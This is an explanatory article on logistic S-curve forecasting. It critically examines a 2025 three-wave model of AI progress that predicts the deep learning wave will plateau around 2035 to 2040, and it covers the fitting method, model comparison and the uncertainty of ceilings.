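# Is AI progress a series of S-curves, and is the deep learning wave near its peak?

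## What is an S-curve, and what does it mean to add several together?

An S-curve, or logistic curve, describes growth that starts out nearly exponential, is fastest at the curve's midpoint and then levels off towards a ceiling. Mathematicians first used it to model human populations, and forecasters later applied it to the spread of new products and technologies. Some forecasters now describe the history of artificial intelligence (AI) as the sum of several S-curves, one for each generation of technology. The most developed version comes from Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), a group based largely at a defence research institute in Beijing. In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, they fitted three such curves to a running count of well-known AI systems. They concluded that the current wave, built on deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of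 data), was growing fastest in about 2024 and will fade around 2035 to 2040 unless a fundamental innovation arrives. They therefore thought a technological singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI improves itself so fast that progress runs away from human control or prediction, was unlikely in the foreseeable future.

### The logistic curve

If a quantity L grows in proportion to its own size, so that dL/dt = rL with a constant rate r, it doubles at regular intervals for ever. Populations and sales cannot do this for long, because they run out of food or of customers. The simplest correction multiplies the growth by the share of the ceiling A that is still free:

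dL/dt = r · L · (1 − L/A)

While L is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As L approaches A, the bracket approaches 0 and growth dies away. The equation is easiest to solve through the ratio of what exists to the room left, L/(A − L). The logarithm of this ratio rises at the constant rate r, so the ratio itself grows exponentially the whole time, even while L is slowing down. Let M be the date at which the ratio equals 1, which is the date at which L is half of A. Then L/(A − L) = exp(r(t − M)). Solving for L, and writing W for 1/r, gives the usual formula:

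L(t) = A / (1 + exp(−(t − M)/W))

A is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never passes. M is the midpoint, or inflection point. W is the width in years, and a larger W means a slower rise. The curve takes about 4.4 widths to rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling.

Take a ceiling of 100, a midpoint of 2020 and a width of 5 years.

| Year | Level | Growth per year | Growth as % of level |
|---|---|---|---|
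| 2000 | 1.8 | 0.35 | 19.6 |
| 2010 | 11.9 | 2.1 | 17.6 |
| 2015 | 26.9 | 3.9 | 14.6 |
| 2020 | 50.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 2025 | 73.1 | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| 2030 | 88.1 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 2040 | 98.2 | 0.35 | 0.4 |

Yearly growth follows a symmetrical bell curve. It equals L(A − L)/(AW), which peaks at A/(4W) when L is half of A. Here the peak is 100/20, or 5 a year. Percentage growth falls from the start and has halved by the midpoint, so a falling percentage alone does not show that a technology is past its midpoint.

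The logistic curve is symmetric because of how it models resistance to growth. Cramer (2003), in *The origins and development of the logit model*, recounts how the curve's inventor tried several terms for this resistance; the logistic is the case in which it rises with the square of the size already reached. The Gompertz curve, another S-shaped curve, which medical researchers use for tumours, is steepest at about 37% of its ceiling, with 63% of the rise still ahead. Specialists disagree about whether logistic growth reflects a natural law. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, regards well-established logistic growth as the action of such a law, provided that something able to multiply is competing for a limited resource. Royama (2021), in *Logistic Law of Population Growth*, calls the classical curve an empirical law without theoretical bases, even in ecology, where it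 has its longest record.

### Two meanings of "peak"

"Near its peak" can mean that a technology is growing at its fastest or that it has almost stopped growing. On a logistic curve, these two points are often more than a decade apart. Growth is fastest at the midpoint, with half the rise still to come. The plateau comes later, when the level is close to the ceiling and hardly changes. In the example, growth is fastest in 2020, and the level does not reach 95 until almost 2035.

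Jin and colleagues divide the curve into four stages, which they call emerging, growth, maturity and saturation. Each lasts one standard deviation of the hump, or about 1.8 widths. For a curve with a width of 5 years and a midpoint in 2020, maturity runs from 2020 to 2029, as the level climbs from 50 to 86, and saturation runs from 2029 to 2038 and ends at 97. So a forecast of peak speed in 2024 implies that the deep learning wave will add about as much after 2024 as it had added before. This can be easy to miss because Jin and colleagues describe the third wave as "nearing its zenith" and expect deep learning technologies to "decline" around 2035 to 2040. The level of a logistic curve never declines, so the decline can only be in its speed, which they also read as the "heat" of the field.

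What a plateau means also depends on what the vertical axis measures. If L is a running total of papers or systems, the hump is the number that researchers add each year, and a plateau means that they add almost none. If L is itself a yearly number, a plateau means that output holds steady at its highest rate. Modis, who estimates that he has made 15,000 to 20,000 logistic fits, fitted Microsoft's quarterly revenue both as a running total and as raw figures, and got very different forecasts. He offers no universal rule for choosing, but he thinks running totals suit something temporary, such as a single product whose market will fill up, and raw figures suit something that will last, such as the internet. Jin and colleagues fitted running totals.

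### Adding the curves

A multi-logistic model is a sum of logistic curves, each with its own ceiling, midpoint and width, on top of a starting level a₀:

L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + exp(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

Each component S-curve is called a wave and is described by three numbers, so a sum of three waves takes nine numbers, plus a tenth for the starting level. Each wave's speed rises and then falls, which makes a hump when plotted over time, and the speed of the total is the sum of these humps.

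The shape of the graph depends on the spacing between waves. Suppose a second wave, identical to the one in the table, follows the first. If their midpoints are 40 years apart, the total looks like a staircase. Growth reaches 5 a year, drops to 0.7 between the steps, and climbs back to 5. At 20 years, growth dips only from about 5.4 a year to 4.2 before recovering. At 10 years the dip is gone, and the total looks like one larger S-curve. It rises fastest halfway between the two midpoints, when the first wave is slowing and the second has not yet reached its peak speed. For two equal waves, growth has a single peak once the midpoints are closer than about 2.6 widths.

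It is therefore not always possible to tell how many waves a total contains by looking at it, and a fitting program has the same difficulty. Modis notes that a large S-curve can break down into a cascade of smaller ones. For what he calls a harmonious succession, he recommends introducing change so that the new process is about 3% complete when the old one is about 90% complete. The mathematics does not guarantee that a second wave will arrive on time, or at all, and the sum contains only the waves the modeller puts into it.

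### Where the method comes from

The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published the curve in 1838 as a law of population. According to MacTutor's *Pierre François Verhulst*, he accepted Malthus's principle that populations tend to grow geometrically, but only if one ignores the increasing difficulty of finding food. In 1845 he passed the curve through three censuses and estimated population ceilings of 6.6 million for Belgium and 40 million for France. When Cramer wrote, the two countries had 10.2 million and 58.7 million people. The American biologist Raymond Pearl and the mathematician Lowell Reed rediscovered the curve in 1920. It fit the United States censuses from 1790 to 1910 well and gave a ceiling of 197 million, but the country had about 270 million people by Cramer's time.

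Around 1970, J. C. Fisher and R. H. Pry of General Electric modelled how one technology replaces another, with the new technology's market share following a logistic curve. The forecaster knows the ceiling in advance in this case, because no product can take more than 100% of its market. Fisher and Pry plotted the ratio of share won to share remaining on a logarithmic scale, which turns the S-curve into a straight line. This method is still in use.

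Cesare Marchetti, at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, applied the idea to invention in *Society as a Learning System* (1980). He took lists of basic innovations, meaning those that start a new industry, which the economist Gerhard Mensch had grouped into waves. He plotted the share of each list completed by each date and found good logistic fits for cycles centred on 1802, 1857 and 1921. From their spacing he projected another centred on 1980, which would launch about 100 new industries before the end of the century. This is a close precursor of the AI model, which also counts innovations wave by wave. But Marchetti measured each wave as a fraction of a closed list, which always reaches 100%, so his method guaranteed that the curve would flatten and his findings concern only the shape of its path to that point.

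Meyer (1994), in *Bi-logistic growth*, moved from separate curves to a sum, modelling systems that pass through two phases of logistic growth, either in sequence or overlapping. Populations that exceeded the limits Verhulst had calculated may have begun a second wave of growth. Marchetti, Meyer and Ausubel (1996), in *Human Population Dynamics Revisited with the Logistic Model*, described the population of England since 1541 as the sum of two curves, one with a limit of 5 million, which they attributed to medieval technology, and another that adds 48 million and has its midpoint in 1892. They described Japan similarly, with 103 million added to a base of 33 million after the country opened itself to Western technology. For the United States they used four curves, but acknowledged that the fit was only "not bad", that other fits were equally good, and that the method "does not say what will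 come next". Meyer, Yung and Ausubel later extended the procedure to any number of curves and called it "loglet analysis", from "logistic" and "wavelet".

Growth that passes an earlier limit can also be modelled as a single process whose limit rises, rather than as a sum of S-curves. In *Carrying capacity*, Meyer and Ausubel (1999) let the limit itself rise along an S-curve as new technologies spread and make room for further growth. They reanalysed the populations of England and Japan this way, and both appeared to support the model. The same population history can therefore be described as a second wave or as a first wave whose limit moved, and a good fit alone is not enough to tell which description is right.

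### The three waves of AI

The usual history of AI begins with the Dartmouth conference of 1956, where the field got its name. In the first wave, up to about 1974, researchers wrote programs that manipulated symbols to prove theorems, solve puzzles and handle a little English, and some built simple neural networks. The results fell far short of the promises, and a slump (an "AI winter") lasted until about 1980. The second wave was expert systems, which applied large sets of if-then rules drawn from human specialists. Companies bought them eagerly for some years, then found them expensive to maintain and useless outside their narrow subjects, and a second slump ran from about 1987 to 1993. The third wave is deep learning, which includes today's large language models. Many accounts date its breakthrough to 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest called ImageNet by a wide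 margin. Jin and colleagues summarise the pattern as "three peaks and two troughs".

These dates are conventions, and they leave an awkward gap between 1993 and 2012, when statistical methods spread through speech recognition, web search and spam filtering without much talk of a boom. Other authors divide the history by method. John Launchbury of DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, also counted three waves, but his first covers all systems built on handwritten knowledge, including expert systems, his second covers both statistical learning and deep learning, and his third had yet to come. One could equally start a new wave with large language models. Jin and colleagues do not, because they argue that these models extend existing deep learning designs and lack a major theoretical breakthrough. They made that judgement before fitting any curves, and it affects the forecast considerably,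 because a separate wave for language models would need its own midpoint estimate.

### The singularity

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity stops being well defined, for instance because it becomes infinite. World population once seemed to be heading for one. Marchetti and colleagues point out that its growth rate kept rising until around 1970, and that equations fitted to five centuries of data gave an infinite population at a finite date. A quantity that grows exponentially has no singularity, because it is finite at every date, however fast it grows.

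The technological use of the word "singularity" has three main sources. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He thought people would probably build such a machine in the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularised the term "singularity" in 1993 for the moment after which the old ways of predicting human affairs no longer work. He expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil described the singularity as a period of technological change so rapid that it transforms human life irreversibly. He put human-level AI at about 2029 and the singularity at 2045. Good's idea is about a mechanism, Vinge's is about the limits of prediction and Kurzweil's is about pace, so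 evidence against one is not necessarily evidence against the others.

Jin and colleagues define the singularity in two ways. In their abstract, it is the irreversible transformation that occurs when AI comprehensively surpasses human abilities. In their introduction, it is the point at which superintelligent AI sets off an intelligence explosion, with development continuing at "an infinite exponential rate". AI could meet the first definition, but not the second, on a curve that later flattens.

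## How was a three-wave curve fitted to the history of AI?

Jin and colleagues fitted a sum of three logistic curves to a running count of well-known AI systems. They took the number of waves from the usual history of the field and used a computer to find the ceilings, midpoints and widths that best matched the count. Their paper came out as a preprint in February 2025 and appeared the same year in *Physica A*, a journal of statistical physics. The figures below come from the preprint.

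### The running count

The count covers 1950 to 2023 in four series: all systems, those from academia, those from industry, and those from collaborations between the two. Each series has 60 points for 74 calendar years, so 14 years have no point. The figures come through the statistics website Our World in Data. Its *Share of notable AI systems by researcher affiliation* (2024) attributes the underlying list to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in machine learning, and defines a collaboration as a system with at least 30% of its authors from academia and at least 30% from industry.

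The database's entry rules affect the shape of the curve. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, which dates from about the time of the data, requires every system to have a learning component. A system is notable if it improved on the best result on a recognised benchmark, had more than 1,000 citations, was historically relevant or had significant use. The learning requirement excludes programs that run entirely on handwritten rules, such as the classic expert systems usually associated with the second wave.

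Coverage is also uneven. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, which describes the database as of June 2026, calls coverage before 2010 "quite sparse" and gives 215 models from before that year against 3,306 after it. The compilers drew the early entries from textbooks and reviews rather than from a systematic search, so some of the jump from the early waves to the deep learning wave must reflect how people searched. Less prominent new models can take months to enter the database, and in autumn 2023 Epoch AI was planning to add 1,000 more systems. The last few points have the most influence on the midpoint of the current wave. If systems are missing there, growth looks slower than it was, and the fitted midpoint comes out too early.

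### Finding the parameters

The model is the multi-logistic sum with three waves, which has ten parameters including the starting level a₀. Any choice of values for them gives a predicted count for each year. The method of least squares subtracts each prediction from the real count, squares the difference and adds up the squares. The best parameters are those that make this sum, S, as small as possible. For a straight line, algebra gives the answer in one step. A logistic curve has no such shortcut, because the midpoint and width sit inside an exponential, so the computer has to improve a guess little by little. Jin and colleagues used the Levenberg-Marquardt algorithm, a standard procedure for this:

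1. Start with a guess for every parameter and calculate the 60 differences between the count y and the curve L.
2. Calculate how much each prediction would change if each parameter moved slightly. These rates of change form a table, J, with a row for each point and a column for each parameter.
3. Treat the rates as constant and solve (JᵀJ + λ·diag(JᵀJ)) δ = Jᵀ(y − L) for δ, the change to make in the parameters.
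4. Make the change and recalculate S. If S has fallen, keep the new parameters and reduce λ. If it has risen, go back, increase λ and solve again.
5. Stop when further changes hardly affect S.

The damping factor λ controls the size of each step. With λ near zero, the algorithm takes the step that would reach the best fit if the predictions changed linearly with the parameters. This is fast near the best fit but can overshoot badly far from it. A large λ gives short steps in a direction that reduces the error.

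The fitted values below show roughly how large the entries in J are. In 2023 the third wave was at 42% of its ceiling, so raising that ceiling by 1 raises the predicted count for 2023 by 0.42. If the ceiling were the only unknown and 2023 the only data point, a count 10 systems above the curve would raise the fitted ceiling by 24. Moving the midpoint earlier raises the 2023 prediction at a rate of about 93 systems per year of shift.

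The algorithm reduces the error step by step from its starting guesses, and with several overlapping waves it can stop at a solution that is good but not the best. Jin and colleagues do not report their starting guesses. To check the idea, they also fitted each wave separately to its own period. The separate curves followed the data well except during the transitions between waves, which the three-wave sum followed better.

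### The fitted curve, worked by hand

For the series of all systems, the search ended at these values. The range and peak speed follow from the other columns.

| Wave | Ceiling | Midpoint | Width (years) | Range | Peak speed (systems a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15.20 | 1957.25 | 2.25 | 1950–1965 | 1.7 |
| Second | 63.44 | 1993.25 | 7.32 | 1967–2020 | 2.2 |
| Third | 1,664.85 | 2024.46 | 4.33 | 2009–2040 | 96 |

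The range comes from the formula σ = πw/√3, which converts a wave's width, w, into the standard deviation of the hump in yearly growth. For the third wave, σ is 3.1416 × 4.33 / 1.732, or about 7.86 years. Jin and colleagues follow a convention in which a wave runs from two σ before its midpoint to two σ after it, so the third wave runs from 2009 to 2040 (2024.46 ± 15.7). They forecast a plateau between 2035 and 2040. The formula does not produce the 2035 date, but the range from their separate fit to AI papers ends in 2036.

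The fitted count for 2023 is the sum of the three waves' contributions and the starting level a₀, whose value the paper omits. The first wave reached its ceiling long ago and contributes 15.2. The second is 29.75 years past its midpoint, or 4.06 widths, and contributes 63.44/(1 + exp(−4.06)), or 62.4. The third is 1.46 years short of its midpoint, or 0.337 widths, and contributes 1,664.85/(1 + exp(0.337)), or 693.4. Together, the waves contribute 771. The same calculation gives the forecast.

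| Year | Total systems | New systems a year | Third wave, % of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 771 | 94 | 42 |
| Mid-2024 | 910 | 96 | 50 |
| 2030 | 1,381 | 66 | 78 |
| 2035 | 1,609 | 29 | 92 |
| 2040 | 1,699 | 10 | 97 |

This forecast shows progress slowing, but hardly stagnating in the near term. The curve adds about 930 systems between 2023 and 2040, more than in the field's whole history up to 2023, as Jin and colleagues point out.

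The first two waves add up to only 79 systems, less than 5% of the three waves' combined ceiling of 1,743, and the model uses three parameters to fit a first wave of 15 systems. The second wave is also mistimed, with its fastest growth in 1993, at the end of the second AI winter. The fitted curve adds about 1.5 systems a year between 1980 and 1987, the boom years for expert systems, and 2.2 a year in the slump from 1987 to 1993. The absence of rule-based programs from the data probably explains much of this. Jin and colleagues credit the second wave with backpropagation, long short-term memory networks and convolutional networks, all neural network methods that led to deep learning. The fit does find an earlier, slower period of growth, but it isn't the expert systems boom, and the "three peaks and two troughs" that motivated the model do not appear in the fitted speeds at the conventional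 dates.

The academic series matches the usual history better, with a second wave that runs from 1975 to 1997 and has its midpoint in 1986. In the industry series, the second wave is so wide that the same formula puts its end in 2046, thirteen years after the end of the third wave.

### Comparison with other curves

Jin and colleagues used several scores to compare their model with four others: a single logistic curve, an exponential, a polynomial and the log-periodic power law, a function from the study of financial crashes.

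R-squared, or R², measures the share of the variation that a curve accounts for. It equals 1 − S/T, where T is the sum of squared differences between the counts and their average, so a perfect fit scores 1. High scores are easy to get with running totals, because the count rises from almost nothing to 771 and any curve that rises in roughly the same way accounts for most of the variation. Even the worst of the five curves scores 0.92.

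The Akaike information criterion (AIC) sets closeness of fit against the number of parameters, since a curve with more parameters can bend further to follow the data. The version in the paper is

AIC = N ln(S/N) + 2k

where N is the number of points and k the number of free parameters. Lower is better, and only differences between models of the same data mean anything. With 60 points, an extra parameter has to reduce S by a little over 3% to be worth including.

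| Model, all systems | Free parameters | Typical miss (systems) | Mean error (%) | AIC | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-wave logistic | 9 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 168.55 | 0.9996 |
| Log-periodic power law | 7 | 3.7 | 15.4 | 168.88 | 0.9995 |
| Single logistic | 3 | 21 | 49.8 | 371.08 | 0.9847 |
| Exponential | 1 | 40 | 34.7 | 443.68 | 0.9452 |
| Polynomial | 3 | 47 | 121.9 | 467.94 | 0.9231 |

The last three columns are from the paper. The number of parameters, k, can be calculated from the AIC and the reduced chi-square, S/(N − k), which the paper also reports, because both scores depend on S and k. The typical miss, the square root of S/N, then follows from k and the reduced chi-square. For the log-periodic power law, no whole number k fits both scores, so the table uses seven, the number of parameters in its standard form. The three-wave model has nine free parameters rather than ten, so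 its starting level was fixed, presumably at zero.

The result for the exponential is more surprising. Its two scores agree to the second decimal place if k, the number of fitted parameters, is 1, and the same is true in the academic, industry and collaboration series. With k = 2, the AIC for all systems would have been 444.66. But an ordinary exponential has two parameters, a size and a growth rate, so one of them must have been fixed. An exponential with both free fits much better. For example, one that passes through 775 systems in 2023 and grows at a continuous rate of 13.9% a year has a typical distance of about 21 systems from the published three-wave curve over 1950 to 2023. That is about as close as the single logistic came to the data.

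Jin and colleagues write that the exponential's poor fit "strongly refutes" the view that AI will keep growing exponentially. Most of the gap between the exponential and the single logistic seems to come from the exponential's missing parameter. The three-wave model still fits much better than both, because no single curve of either kind can follow both the small early counts and the steep recent ones. This shows that the number of AI systems did not grow at a constant percentage rate for 73 years, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the current wave is levelling off. A test of that would keep the two early waves and replace only the third with an exponential, which Jin and colleagues do not do.

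### The log-periodic power law

This function comes close to a tie with the three-wave model, and its implications for the future can be the opposite. The physicist Didier Sornette developed it to predict when a financial bubble will end. In its usual form it has seven parameters:

y(t) = A + B(t_c − t)^m + D(t_c − t)^m · cos(ω ln(t_c − t) + φ)

Here t_c is a critical date, and the curve's value depends on the time left until then. In *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, which proposes the function for AI forecasting, Runchey explains that A, B, D and φ only set the height, scale and alignment of the curve, while the exponent m determines whether it is heading for a crisis. If m lies between 0 and 1 and B is negative, the curve rises to A at the critical date while its slope grows without limit. With m = 0.5, for example, the underlying slope is ten times as steep one year before the date as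 it was a hundred years before. After the date, the formula gives no real-number value.

The cosine adds oscillations that speed up toward the critical date, completing a cycle each time the remaining time shrinks by a factor of exp(2π/ω). Runchey reports that Sornette usually finds ω between 6 and 8 in financial crashes, which gives a factor of about 2.2 to 2.8. With a factor of 2.5, successive bumps would come 100, 40, 16 and 6.4 years before the critical date. A function like this can easily match a history of booms and slumps that ends in very steep growth, which is probably why it fits the AI count so well.

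When fitted to all systems, this function has an AIC 0.33 higher than the three-wave model's. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of less than 2 is no real reason to prefer either model. The size of the gap is uncertain because the paper's scores for this function are inconsistent. Recalculating the AIC from seven parameters and the printed reduced chi-square would give 170.8, a gap of 2.3, which is still small. In the collaboration series, the function's printed reduced chi-square is nine times the multi-logistic model's, which cannot be right because both were fitted to the same 60 points and have the same R² to four decimal places.

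The three-wave model does have advantages. Its average percentage error is 3.4% against 15.4%, so it follows the small early counts much better. It also has the lower AIC in all four series, with a decisive lead in academia (86.8 against 156.6) and a modest one in industry (115.6 against 120.4).

Even so, the near-tie undermines the argument from goodness of fit, because the two leading models fit the record up to 2023 almost equally well, yet one must flatten after 2024 while the other can accelerate towards a date at which its slope becomes infinite. This is not evidence for a singularity. Jin and colleagues publish neither the critical date nor the exponent, m, and Runchey notes that an m of, say, 1.5 would mean rapid growth with no critical point. The scores support the claim that past growth was uneven and came in more than one phase, but they do not establish that each phase, including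 the present one, is an S-curve.

Runchey values the log-periodic function because it can be proven wrong if the predicted dates pass and nothing changes. The three-wave curve can also be proven wrong, since it implies that yearly additions will fall by about a third between 2024 and 2030. But if they rise instead, a forecaster can add a fourth wave and keep the theory.

### Weaknesses of the method

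Jin and colleagues set the number of waves by hand. They used three for all systems and for academia, but two for industry and collaborations, reasoning that the first wave took place almost entirely in universities. They could have used the AIC to compare two, three and four waves, but did not. A model with three terms has to flatten once the third is complete, so the plateau is an assumption of the model. The data can determine at most its date and height, and may not determine a ceiling at all when the wave is not yet halfway up.

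Jin and colleagues used all 60 points both to fit the curves and to score them. A high score therefore shows that nine parameters are enough to trace the series, but doesn't show that the curve can predict a year outside the data. In their section on cross-validation, they fit more logistic curves to other series (AI papers, internet users and transistors on graphics chips), although the term normally means predicting data held back from the fit. A more direct test would be to fit the model to the years up to 2015, when the third wave stood at about 10% of its fitted ceiling, and compare its forecast with the data for the next eight years.

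Using running totals also makes the fit appear more certain than it is. Our World in Data builds the cumulative series by adding each year's count to the previous total, so if the compilers find ten extra systems from 2005, every total from 2005 onwards rises by ten. The errors in neighbouring years are therefore closely related, but least squares and the AIC, in the forms the paper uses, treat them as independent. Sixty related points hold less information than sixty independent ones, so the differences in AIC also look more decisive than they are. Fitting the sum of humps to the yearly counts would avoid most of the problem, but R² would be much lower.

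The 95% confidence band around the forecast has a more basic fault. The paper calculates the standard error of a prediction for year x_t as

√( σ̂² [ 1/n + (x_t − x̄)² / Σxᵢ² ] )

where σ̂² is the error variance and x̄ the average year. This is the formula for a straight line, with a slip in the denominator, which should be Σ(xᵢ − x̄)². It allows for uncertainty in the height and slope of a line, but not in a ceiling, a midpoint or a width. With calendar years and the published error variance of 14.46, it gives a band of about ±1 system in 2040, and correcting the slip widens this to only about ±3. The forecast it surrounds is for some 930 new systems.

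The paper's tables give a better idea of the uncertainty because they include two ways of fitting the same records. The separate fits for academia, industry and collaborations add up to 768 systems in 2023, almost the same as the 771 from the fit to all systems. But the separate curves level off at a combined 1,255 systems instead of 1,743, which leaves only half as much growth after 2023. Their combined growth peaks at about 86 systems a year in 2022 and falls to about 25 a year by 2030, compared with 66 in the fit to all systems. The data also include a few other kinds of organisation, such as non-profits, but the close agreement in 2023 suggests that these account for little of the difference.

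### The forecast and its condition

Jin and colleagues are more confident about the model than these problems justify. They write that it "almost perfectly" describes the history of AI and that multi-logistic growth could be an objective law of the technology's development. Apart from the forecast, they draw three conclusions from the parameters. Industry has taken over from academia as the main source of new systems. Each wave starts growing before the previous one ends. The second wave, the longest, connected the early work to deep learning. The first conclusion is the safest, because it depends on who built the systems already counted and not on where the curves end.

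The forecast holds only if no fundamental innovation appears, and Jin and colleagues expect that one will. They describe their outlook as "short-term pessimism but long-term optimism", and look to complexity theory, cognitive science and a better understanding of how language models work for the next breakthrough. They think a fourth wave will probably begin quietly when the third is nearly exhausted, as happened before. They also plan to refit the model every year.

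The precedent for that timing is thin, because there have been only two transitions between waves and only one of them fits. In 2009 the second wave had reached 90% of its ceiling and the third almost 3%, which happens to match the succession that Modis recommends. If a fourth wave followed the same pattern, it would be about 3% complete in 2034. But in the earlier transition, the first wave had been almost complete for years when the second reached 3%.

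The fit also cannot show whether the condition still holds, because a new wave barely changes a running total while it is small. If a fourth wave had begun before 2023, perhaps with large language models, the model, which has only three terms, would have counted its first systems as late growth in the third wave, deep learning.

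## Can a ceiling be known before growth slows?

A ceiling can be known only roughly before growth slows, unless something outside the data sets the limit. Jin and colleagues estimated from their fit that their data, which ended in 2023, covered 42% of the deep learning wave. Early on, S-curves with many different ceilings look almost the same. They diverge in the most recent years, where the records are least complete.

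### Why early data hardly constrain the ceiling

In the formula L(t) = A / (1 + exp(−(t − M)/W)), the exponential is much larger than 1 at dates well before the midpoint. Dropping the 1 leaves

L(t) ≈ A · exp((t − M)/W)

which is plain exponential growth. The ceiling A and the midpoint M now affect the curve only through the product A · exp(−M/W), so a higher ceiling and a later midpoint cancel out. A ceiling ten times as high gives the same early curve if the midpoint comes W · ln 10 years later.

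The published third wave has a ceiling of 1,665, a midpoint of 2024.5 and a width of 4.33 years. A ceiling ten times higher corresponds to a midpoint 10 years later, at about 2034.4.

| Year | Ceiling 1,665 | Ceiling 16,650 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 57 | 59 | 3% |
| 2015 | 168 | 185 | 10% |
| 2019 | 368 | 459 | 25% |
| 2023 | 693 | 1,109 | 60% |
| 2030 | 1,303 | 4,403 | 238% |

In 2010 nobody could have told these curves apart by counting systems. By 2023 a gap of 60% should be obvious, so the data are evidence against a ceiling ten times as high, at least for a curve of this width.

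Smaller changes to the ceiling are much harder to exclude, because the curve's width can be adjusted too. A curve with twice the ceiling (3,330), a midpoint in late 2029 and a width of 5.0 years matches the published wave in 2015 and 2023. Before 2023 the two are never more than 18 systems apart. The published model typically misses the counts by only 3.5 systems, so the lower ceiling fits better if the counts are accurate. But 18 systems is about 4% of the wave's total at that point, and the count could easily be wrong by that much. The forecasts differ far more, since in 2030 the published wave adds 66 systems and is well past its peak speed, while the other adds 166 and has only just reached its peak.

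The ceiling is hard to estimate early because it affects growth only through the term L/A in the growth equation, dL/dt = rL(1 − L/A), where L is the level and A is the ceiling. When the level is 5% of the ceiling, this term slows growth by 5%, which ordinary yearly fluctuations can easily hide. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* describes forecasting an S-curve as an attempt to estimate the strength of this damping, which may be invisible in the early data. Fitting a logistic curve will still produce a ceiling because, as *A General Description of Growth Trends* (2022) points out, choosing a logistic already implies one.

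### How much depends on the latest count

Three equally spaced points, such as Verhulst's three censuses, are enough to determine a logistic curve. If u₀, u₁ and u₂ are the values of 1/L at the three dates, the ceiling follows from

1/A = (u₀u₂ − u₁²) / (u₀ + u₂ − 2u₁)

The formula returns the ceiling of 1,665 when applied to the published third wave in 2007, 2015 and 2023. The next table keeps the counts for 2007 and 2015 and changes only the count for 2023.

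| Count for 2023 | Ceiling | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 10% lower | 1,212 | 2022.7 |
| As fitted | 1,665 | 2024.5 |
| 10% higher | 2,411 | 2026.4 |
| 20% higher | 3,869 | 2028.8 |
| 41% higher | none | none |

If 10% of the systems are missing from the last point, the estimated ceiling is about a third too low and the estimated date of fastest growth is two years too early. If 41% are missing, the three points lie on an exponential once corrected, and the fit has no ceiling. Raising the last point by 10% raises the estimated ceiling by 45%, while lowering it by 10% reduces the ceiling by only 27%, so the range of plausible ceilings extends much further above the estimate than below it.

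A least-squares fit to 60 points would react less to a single bad count. But databases are usually missing entries from several recent years at once, and until those are added, the end of the curve bends in the same direction as it would under real saturation. Records in other fields are also revised. When Modis returned to his curve of US AIDS cases after ten years, he found that the old data had changed by up to 80%.

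### How much of the curve is enough

*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Alain Debecker and Modis, 1994) measured the uncertainty by simulation. Debecker and Modis added random errors to data generated from known S-curves, fitted new curves to the results and checked how closely the fits recovered the originals. Their rule of thumb, based on some 35,000 fits, is that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the ceiling will be within 20% of the fitted value, with 90% confidence.

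Modis has given different confidence levels for the same rule. His 2007 article gives 95%. The study's abstract gives 90%, and so does his 1992 book, which *S-curves (Theodore Modis)* (2021) quotes as promising success "nine times out of ten". The lower figure is safer to use.

The study also produced tables for other situations. In *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics*, Modis (2024) applied them to energy data ending in 2017 and 2018.

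| Series | Share of curve covered | Uncertainty in ceiling | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US oil, traditional extraction | 85% | ±2.8% | 95% |
| World energy consumption | 70% | ±14% | 90% |
| US oil, fracking | 30% | ±30% | 95% |

Nobody can know that half the curve has passed without already having a good idea of the ceiling. The fit puts the deep learning wave at 42% of the curve, just short of the rule's requirement, and an uncertainty of 20% would put the ceiling between about 1,330 and 2,000 systems. But the 42% depends on the fitted ceiling. If the ceiling is really 3,330, the same data cover only 21% of the curve, and the forecaster has used the wrong row of the table.

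The simulation also started from true S-curves with random errors, so its tables show how well a fit recovers a ceiling that exists. They don't account for the chance that growth follows another curve or that a second wave begins. *Strategic forecasting of internet of things technologies through patent social network* (2023), which fits logistic curves to patent counts, is more cautious and warns that the ceiling may be highly uncertain and unstable when a technology is new. *Why is forecasting s-curves hard?* (2020) reports that in studies of how a drug's effect rises with its dose, a good model needs data that reach at least 95% of the maximum effect. Drug researchers can usually get those data by raising the dose, but forecasters can't collect data from the future.

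### The bias towards low ceilings

Modis defends logistic forecasting but warns that it usually underestimates the ceiling. Whatever program the forecaster uses, he writes, the fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the constraints of the procedure allow, and errors in the data make this worse. He recommends running several fits with different weights on the data points and keeping the one with the highest ceiling, "within reason". This involves a good deal of personal judgement, and the chosen fit usually gives extra weight to the recent points, which later revisions are most likely to change. If the bias affects the AI counts too, the true peak is more likely to come after 2024 than before it.

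He also found that errors in the parameters are correlated. In the extracts from his 1992 book, the slower the estimated growth, the larger the estimated final size. The doubled ceiling above shows the same pattern, since its curve had to be wider and slower to match the record.

Modis calls whatever multiplies and competes in logistic growth a "species", and it must remain recognisably the same throughout. He thinks the Soviet Union suits an S-curve better than the United States does, because it began at a definite moment and changed little inside, while the United States took 150 years to form and kept absorbing new peoples. Notable AI systems are a doubtful species by this standard. The count includes both a small image classifier from 2012 and a language model that writes software, and it is unclear what limited resource the two compete for. Researchers' attention and money for computing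 are possibilities, but neither has a fixed size. Modis also accepts a good fit to a large section of an S-curve as evidence in itself of logistic growth, but that argument is weak with less than half the curve in view.

### The Nobel forecast

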